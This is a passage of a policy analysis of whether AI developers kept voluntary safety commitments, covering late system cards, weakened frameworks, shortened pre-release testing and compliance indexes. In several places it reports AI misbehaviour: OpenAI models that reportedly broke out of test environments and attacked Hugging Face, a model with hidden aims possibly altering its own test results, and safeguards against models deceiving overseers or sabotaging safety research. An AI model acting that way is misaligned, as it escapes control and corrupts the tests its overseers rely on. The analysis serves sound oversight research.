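On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, 23 days later. OpenAI began offering the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers the same day, according to Willison (2025). An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, complained that OpenAI had promised the card only for this wider release.

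The tool was a significant product. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI announced that the tool had set a record of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. OpenAI says in the card that it tested the tool before the first launch. It rated the tool medium in all four risk categories, the highest score at which its framework then allowed a release. If that account is right, OpenAI ran the promised tests and only the document was late. Waiting for the cheaper subscription makes little sense as a reason for the delay, since anyone with $200 could already use the tool. But the delay did not breach the White House text, which set no date.

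Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, adds that the card's first version did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

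Google had promised the G7 governments and the Seoul summit that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. The sentence of the G7 code that Fortune quotes has no exception for experimental systems, but it also has no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise by reporting three weeks after the release. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because the public could use the model, and PauseAI considers it essentially the same as the preview version that Google released on 16 April.

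On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter that PauseAI published. They called the delay in publishing the model card "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Fortune reported. They also objected that the card had little detail on outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

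That statement does not include the date the institute received the model. Campaigners say the institute had no access before the release. If so, this is more serious than the late card, because an institute that sees a model only after the public does cannot influence its release. But the Seoul text leaves outside testing largely to the developer's judgement. PauseAI itself concludes that Google violated the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment by publishing so late and saying nothing about outside testing.

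OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). At the same time, OpenAI was promoting the model as a large improvement and reported that paid graders preferred its websites to those made by its predecessor, GPT-4o, 80% of the time.

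The explanation nonetheless fits the White House wording. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, including the one behind Deep Research, so GPT-4.1 was probably not more powerful overall than everything on the market, and OpenAI had probably not promised the missing system card. But a model can be new, popular and risky without being the most powerful, and users might have wanted to hear about any risks in GPT-4.1 from OpenAI first. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford and the other at the security company SplxAI, found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be more misaligned than GPT-4o (more inclined to behave in ways its developer did not intend).

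When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the following month, its head of safety systems defended the decision, saying that the model raised substantial safety considerations, but different ones from a frontier model (Briefly, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). OpenAI also opened a public page with continuing test results for its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. Public criticism had some effect here, though OpenAI still did not issue a card for GPT-4.1.

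#### xAI's deadlines

xAI missed two deadlines for its framework. Like the other Seoul signatories, it had promised to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025. It published only a draft that month and set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the finished text. The watchdog group the Midas Project noticed when that day passed without one, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) has the date 20 August, 102 days after the second deadline and about six months after the first.

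xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, on 9 July, during this gap. On 17 July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing documents. The company's first model card came out together with the framework, 42 days after the release. The card was therefore late, but the missing framework mattered more. Since the draft applied only to future models, xAI had no finished limits that Grok 4 could have broken.

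xAI then released a model over its new limit, a dishonesty rate of 50% on a test called MASK. About a week after publishing the framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The condition, as AI Lab Watch quotes it in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, is for "system deployment" in general and does not mention an exception for coding. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings, adds that a model that carries out tasks by itself arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot.

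This was a clear breach, because xAI set the limit, ran the test, got a result over the limit and released the model. It is weaker evidence of danger. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. If that is right, a developer worried only about catastrophe could ignore the result without acting against its own interest, though it would have little reason to include the test in its framework. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

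### Releases with a card on the day, and a disputed case in 2026

Developers also often published system cards on time. Anthropic published one with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July 2025, the day OpenAI launched that product and the same day Nolan reported on Grok 4. In February 2026, OpenAI published a card with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April, the day of the model's release, and OpenAI updated it a day later. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol among the week's new models, and he already had an article on their system card waiting to be published.

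The 2025 cases are better evidence of voluntary behaviour than those from 2026, because California's SB 53 has required a report with each new frontier model since January 2026. A model card published on time in 2026 may therefore be due to the law. Companies may also publish cards because business customers want to read them, and a card takes little work once the tests have been run.

Under the new legal duty, it matters what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson who was asked about new risk evaluations told the Midas Project that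 Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests and that these supported the launch.

The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, users had access to it for seven days before Google published the documents. This is plausible but unproven, because letting a model think for longer can also raise its scores. A score more than twice as high looks like a material increase in performance under the framework's wording, so Google's first answer was inadequate. Its second answer may satisfy the framework, because promising to evaluate a model doesn't commit Google to publishing the results. But outsiders can't tell whether Google ran a test and kept it private or never ran it.

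| Release | Available from | Card | Delay | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Late; OpenAI says it tested first |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Late; outside testing unclear |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a | Missing, but probably not promised |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Late; no finished framework at release |
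| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None | On the day |
| Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | A week later, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days or none | Disputed |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | None | On the day |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card on time. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as high risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out required safeguards. OpenAI says in the card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold, so the rating was cautious.

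At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against people who misuse the model and against the model itself, in case it deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described several measures against misuse, including automated monitoring and a programme that limits the most advanced abilities to trusted users. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the safeguards against the model itself in place. Gallagher points out that OpenAI says in the card's introduction that it is "activating" the associated safeguards, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

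OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that a model needs the extra safeguards only when it has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had tested for autonomy with indirect measures, and that its internal experts and Safety Advisory Group had judged that the model lacked it. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

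This reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own initiative. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company could not show that the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently. As a precaution, OpenAI assumed without proof that the model had reached the cyber threshold. But it also assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so it did not have to apply the additional safeguards.

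The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it published its narrower interpretation in the card on the day of the release. SB 53 would have let it amend the framework openly instead. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. All three regularly criticize the company, but the text is public, so anyone can check their reading.

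The case could have become the first test of SB 53, which bars companies from violating their own frameworks and from making misleading statements about compliance. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies to do little more than follow plans they wrote themselves.

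Calvin raised a similar question in Fortune in July 2026 about the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that one of them, which it was using internally, had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. Both disputes concern how to interpret a threshold. Such disputes can remain unresolved after a release as long as OpenAI alone decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

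### The pledge of 20% of computing power

Some promises concern resources rather than particular models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

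Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work then told reporters that it had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was still committed to at least 20%, but for "safety efforts across the entire company".

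Altman's version is easier to meet because it can include work on product filters and abuse monitoring that OpenAI would need anyway. The original was also open to dispute, because it set no minimum for any one year. OpenAI could provide most of the computing power near the end of the four-year period, which runs until July 2027. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it would be a much smaller share of what the company has now. Neither version required OpenAI to publish figures, though a company can do so, as Anthropic did with figures on its own safety work for one sample week of July 2026.

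If the people who spoke to reporters were right, OpenAI broke this promise, and that is stronger evidence against the claim than any late card. Computing power was expensive and scarce, but research on controlling advanced AI directly reduces the risk that OpenAI says it fears, so a company that kept safety promises out of fear for itself should have kept this one. However, most of the evidence for the breach comes from anonymous sources, and Leike's complaint shows that the team ran short of computing power but not how much it received.

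### What the compliance studies counted

People usually notice individual cases because something went wrong. Systematic studies avoid this bias by scoring every company against the same list.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

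The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, their high scores partly reflect what they would have done without promising anything.

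Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of abilities also helps advertise a model. Only two earned the point for sharing information with the government. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that also help them sell their products.

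The scores for protecting model weights do not fit that pattern. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, although they have a commercial reason to guard their weights. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) The most likely explanation is that companies protect their weights but do not publish how. Wang and colleagues say that a zero means they did not find enough public evidence, and that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any.

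The method can also be too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A yes-or-no indicator also gives a late report the same credit as one published on time, so a study using the same method with a later cut-off would still have given Google full credit for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

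#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected material on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew. The institute then averaged their grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

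| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute found nothing in xAI's procedures that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, which fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI also left the institute's questionnaire unanswered for the first time, as did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

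These grades measure how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its word. Only one of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments. Another covers whether the company has endorsed a call to temporarily prohibit superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do. A company could therefore break an ambitious promise and still come first, ahead of one that promised little, did all of it and got a failing grade.

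The reviewers decided for themselves how much each factor counted within an area, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers add the safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but a company can publish both its model weights and a safety framework.

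Transparency scores have a similar limit. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added indicators and companies, so the fall does not show that the same companies disclosed less. IBM scored 95, although it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

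#### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit is the easiest to check, because it only requires seeing whether the document exists. By December 2025, some ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published one, including ten of the original sixteen signatories, according to METR. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework.

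The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, had not met every part of the promise. METR counts Meta because it had published its framework that month. METR's count also includes xAI, which published about six months late and a week later released a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

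## Finding out whether competition caused a change

A weakened promise counts against self-enforcement only if the developer gave it up for gain. A company might also drop a rule because the rule never measured anything, or because a law now serves the same purpose. Outsiders rarely see the discussions behind a change, so they have to infer its cause from the published reasons, the dates, and the old and new texts.

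### Four explanations and how to separate them

Most of the changes since 2023 fit at least one of these explanations:

- Competition: keeping the limit would have cost the developer revenue, customers or technical lead.
- Learning: experience showed that the old rule was badly made.
- Political pressure: a government pushed the developer to drop the limit, or made clear that it would not hold anyone else to one.
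- New law: a statute took over what the rule was for.

If competition caused a change, the developer put a gain above the limit, contrary to the claim. Changes caused by learning or new law don't count against the claim. Political pressure is harder to classify. A government that threatens to cancel contracts makes a limit more expensive to keep, but a developer that gives in has still put its own interest above the limit. A government that only declines to regulate leaves rivals free to go ahead, so its inaction affects the developer through competition.

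A company may also want to release a model on schedule to earn the revenue sooner, whatever its rivals are doing. That motive counts against the unconditional version of the claim as much as competition does, but the rival-dependent version concerns only what rivals do.

The company's own explanation for the change is an obvious place to start. Companies would rather say they learned something than that they needed the money, so an admission that competition mattered deserves more weight than a claim to have improved a rule. Such an admission still doesn't deserve complete trust, because blaming rivals shifts some of the responsibility to them.

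The date of a change is more informative when compared with the company's own releases than with its rivals' releases, because rivals release models so often. Between February and May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Opus 4, so almost any change that spring came within a month of a competitor's launch.

It also matters whether the change removed a duty that was about to take effect, because a company that is only correcting mistakes has no special reason to do so just then. But a company may not study a rule closely until it has to comply, so learning can sometimes produce the same timing. In that case, what replaced the rule can help show the motive. A company that was fixing a fault in a useful rule, rather than avoiding the burden of complying, should want something equally protective in its place.

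### Reports of shortened testing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, but testers of the new o3 model had only days. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the change reckless and thought the company should be becoming more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

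According to the report, OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that it then kept developing. When the company fine-tuned models to see how dangerous they could become, it used only older, less capable ones.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. On fine-tuning, OpenAI said that it followed best practice and documented its methods, in a field with no standard requirement to fine-tune. This answer was weaker, because OpenAI had promised in its own 2023 framework to test fine-tuned versions.

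Public documents give some dates against which to check the account. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The list is most useful where the same outside group tested several models from one company:

| Model | Released | Outside group | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
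| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days in OpenAI's system card) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

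METR had three weeks with o3, so not every tester had only days with that model. METR's shortest period with an OpenAI model came seven months before the Financial Times story. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but it did not state how long they had access to the model, so the comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise.

METR's later experience with OpenAI was better. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI's answers to a new list of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But not every tester had such a good experience. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

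Anthropic gave the British institute less time with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that outside testers needed more than a few days, but says its writer would probably have been comfortable with the release after proper tests.

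Anthropic's staff were also in a hurry. The company released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and disclosed in the system card that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to fix problems under time pressure. A model with hidden aims could use that access to alter its own test results. Anthropic found no evidence of such aims, but warned that staff might accept code they did not fully understand while schedules stayed tight.

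*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks to test a model, despite some recent improvement. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, correct faults in those tests and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule. A developer that tests in a hurry may underestimate Δp from the earlier inequality, the amount its own release adds to the chance of catastrophe. It can then approve a model that its own limit should have stopped, even though the text of its framework has not changed.

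The strongest evidence of schedule pressure inside a company came later. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Some of OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson said OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and had since slowed some of its development.

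The newspaper saw messages written before the attack, so its story doesn't depend entirely on people's memories. The story shows that executives put a release date ahead of a safety concern, but not why they had chosen that date. Tests also get shorter for reasons other than competition. Automation saves time, and a company that improves its models every two months cannot spend six months testing each version. But the company chooses how often to release, and the Financial Times' sources thought OpenAI was rushing because of its competitors.

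### The four cases

| Change | Stated reason | Timing | Did it remove a duty about to fall due? | Did something equally protective replace it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2 | None beyond calling it minor | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Yes, protection against sophisticated insiders | No, only a plan to do more at higher levels | Probably the release schedule; the part played by rivals is unknown |
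| Preparedness Framework version 2 | Faster releases, better methods, harms outside its scope | The same month as o3 and o4-mini | Yes for fine-tuned tests; no for the critical AI research level | Partly: clearer safeguards but weaker outside checks | Mixed; competition is plausible for the cuts to testing |
| RSP 3.0 | Rivals, unclear thresholds, absence of regulation | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, though the nearest duty was cheap | Partly: more reporting but no general pause | Competition for the pause; learning for some thresholds |
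| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | The release was experimental | 22 days after the release | No rule changed, and the card had no fixed date | Yes, the card itself, late | Uncertain; haste and ordinary delay both fit |

RSP 2.2 looks most like a change made for a release. In its public list of versions, Anthropic gives no reason for narrowing the standard. The company may have found, while preparing Opus 4, that it could not guard against employees with legitimate access to its systems. That would be a sort of learning, but the company would have learned that the safeguard was difficult, not that it was useless.

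Google's late model card is the weakest evidence of the four that competition caused a change. A company might release a model before finishing its card because it was racing rivals or because its legal review ran late. If Google did test the model before release, as it said, publishing the card late gained it very little except avoiding questions about the tests.

Each change OpenAI made to its framework needs to be judged separately. The first models it released under the new framework were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI judged that neither reached the high threshold in any of the three risk categories. It could therefore have released them without softening its rule for high-risk models, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrote that rule for o3.

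The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was not testing fine-tuned versions of its newest models, and that same month OpenAI stopped promising to do so for models whose weights it keeps private. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI changed its promise to match what it was already doing. That is consistent with wanting to save time, and nothing in OpenAI's change log explains why the tests had become less useful.

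To partly make up for this, OpenAI would begin publishing reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' abilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These reports help outsiders judge whether a safeguard works, but they do not help them find an ability that only a fine-tuned version would have shown.

#### Three reasons for RSP 3.0

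Anthropic's main argument was about rivals, but it also blamed ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and high-level requirements that were very hard to meet alone. All of these can be true at once, so the useful question is which would have been enough by itself to make the company drop the pause.

Appendix A of the new policy restores a duty to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads the field, or if all its close competitors can show that they are careful. Better tests would not restore the duty, although one would expect them to if poor measurement had been the decisive problem. The absence of regulation also suggests that competition was the cause, because Anthropic mainly wanted regulation to bind the other developers. Competition therefore best explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, while unclear thresholds better explain other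 changes to the policy.

The timing is harder to interpret. The lower research threshold was the commitment closest to taking effect, but dropping it gave Anthropic little short-term relief, because the company already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold required and had promised sabotage reports to the same standard anyway.

Anthropic had more to lose from the next weapons threshold, which required safeguards beyond ASL-3. It concluded in the system card that Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. In a trial with experts, the model helped slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it made errors serious enough to ruin the resulting protocols. But Anthropic found the conclusion less clear than it would have liked. It rewrote the policy 19 days later, when it seemed possible but not certain that it would soon need the more expensive safeguards. A company would have acted at about this time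 whether it was trying to avoid that requirement or wanted to correct a rule honestly before breaking it. The public texts don't show which motive Anthropic had, though records of private discussions might.

### What learning predicts

The case that companies revised their commitments because of what they had learned is stronger than critics of the revisions usually allow. In 2023 nobody had run a safety framework before, and Anthropic left its higher levels mostly undefined because it did not know what they would require. The first thresholds were guesses about abilities that no model yet had. If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold protects no one. It may even do harm. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that the burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had done so.

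The measurement problem had become severe by Opus 4.6. The model's scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer rule out the lower research threshold from test results alone, so the company relied on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, which made for a weak limit. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with present or near-future tools. Some thought it might already do so with sufficiently powerful supporting software, and in one test an experimental version of such software more than doubled the model's performance.

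If the early rules were simply mistaken, though, some should have been too strict and others too lax, and later versions should correct both kinds of error. Of the 18 changes up to September 2025 in the earlier table of changes by type and direction, 13 loosened a rule and five tightened one. Fourteen of the 18 were changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and of those, 11 loosened a rule and three tightened one.

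The count is only a rough guide, because the changes differ greatly in size. Honest learning would also produce mostly looser rules. Careful people who don't know where a danger begins will set their first limits on the safe side, so most of their mistakes will be rules that are too strict. This explanation fits the 2023 promise to find no risk of catastrophe in red-teaming, because no test could have established that there was none. It fits less well for checks such as outside audits, which OpenAI made optional without explaining what was wrong with them.

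A better test is whether developers tighten their rules when new evidence makes a danger look larger. Anthropic's handling of cyberattacks is one case. When it released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had solved nearly every task in one of its main cyber tests and showed abilities the company had expected to see later. The tests had become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic said it would invest in harder tests and closer monitoring, even though its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. If the company was revising its policy in response to what it had learned, we would expect the next version to add a threshold, or at least a firmer promise to watch the danger. Version 3.0, released later that month, removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic may have had good practical reasons to deal with cyber risk elsewhere,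 but the new policy didn't give any.

Other changes fit learning better than competition. In 2026 Anthropic clarified its research threshold, revised its weapons threshold to follow the danger more closely, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. Google DeepMind added manipulation as a risk, which its first framework had omitted. Developers clearly did learn, but the changes that tightened commitments mostly added reports, reviews and new risk categories, while several of those that loosened commitments removed duties to test, protect or stop.

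People who defend a revision as learning may also mean two different things. A company can learn that a rule does nothing for safety, in which case dropping it does the public no harm. It can also learn that a useful rule is more burdensome than it had expected, which raises G, the gain from breaking the limit, in the inequality but leaves the danger unchanged. Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds is of the first kind. Its complaint that higher safeguards are very hard to achieve alone is mostly of the second, except where a safeguard is impossible regardless of effort or spending.

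### How new law changes the evidence

No statute required developers to keep their safety promises in 2024. European duties have applied since August 2025, with fines possible only since August 2026, and California's law has applied since January 2026. A developer may now keep the same promise because of these laws, and its conduct would look the same from outside. A kept promise is therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than it was in 2024.

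OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for their legal duties, which helps a little in telling the motives apart. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation and radiological and nuclear risks. A year earlier, its Preparedness Framework had stopped tracking radiological and nuclear weapons and dropped persuasion, which overlaps heavily with manipulation. The law thus brought back into OpenAI's public commitments some of what the company had voluntarily removed.

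New law is still a poor explanation for the original cuts. OpenAI knew that European rules were coming and may have expected them to cover these risks, but nothing in the reasons it published in 2025 suggests that it did.

Outside audits have followed a similar course. OpenAI made them optional in 2025. Illinois' SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). If OpenAI now hires an auditor for that purpose, the decision won't show whether it would have done so without the law.

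Law also makes it harder to judge what replaced a weakened promise. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when it dropped the pause. Williams and Freund note that their contents broadly match the reports that California requires and those that the European code expects. Anthropic publishes more than it has to, and it explains why it goes ahead despite the risks. But it had to do some of this work anyway, so the voluntary concession was smaller than it appears.

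A law can even encourage weaker promises. California penalizes developers for breaking their published frameworks but does not tell them what limits to set, so every firm commitment adds to a developer's legal risk. That risk may have influenced Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect less than eight weeks after the California law did. However, Anthropic did not give legal risk as a reason, and its separate compliance document may have protected it anyway.

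Laws still leave some decisions to the company. California does not forbid releasing a model merely because it is dangerous. A developer whose framework would block a release can amend the framework and publish its reasons. If it holds the model back instead, it does more than the statute requires, although it may also fear lawsuits or tougher laws.

A legal standard does not always change what companies do. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but the British institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6, half a year after the code's duties began. The institute did only part of the testing, but its short window suggests the code had not yet slowed the release schedule much.

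Unenforceable agreements cause a milder form of the same difficulty. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four independent groups to assess its models, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. OpenAI presented this as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies had signed in September. But on 12 September, before the accord existed, Altman had already pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluator agreements and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but finds that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

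## Releases held back or restricted before any accident

If self-interest is enough to prevent catastrophes, developers must sometimes hold back or restrict a release because of warning signs alone, before any accident. Cases in which they did so are the strongest possible evidence that self-interest is enough. But these cases are easy to overrate, because companies delay products for many reasons, and citing caution makes them look best.

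A case has to pass four questions before it counts for much:

1. Was the model ready to sell?
2. Did the developer lose revenue or technical lead by holding it back?
3. Was safety the reason, and not a shortage of computing capacity, poor quality or a government order?
4. Can anyone outside the company confirm this?

If no rival has a comparable model, even a case that passes all four does not show what the developer would do under competitive pressure.

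### GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight model

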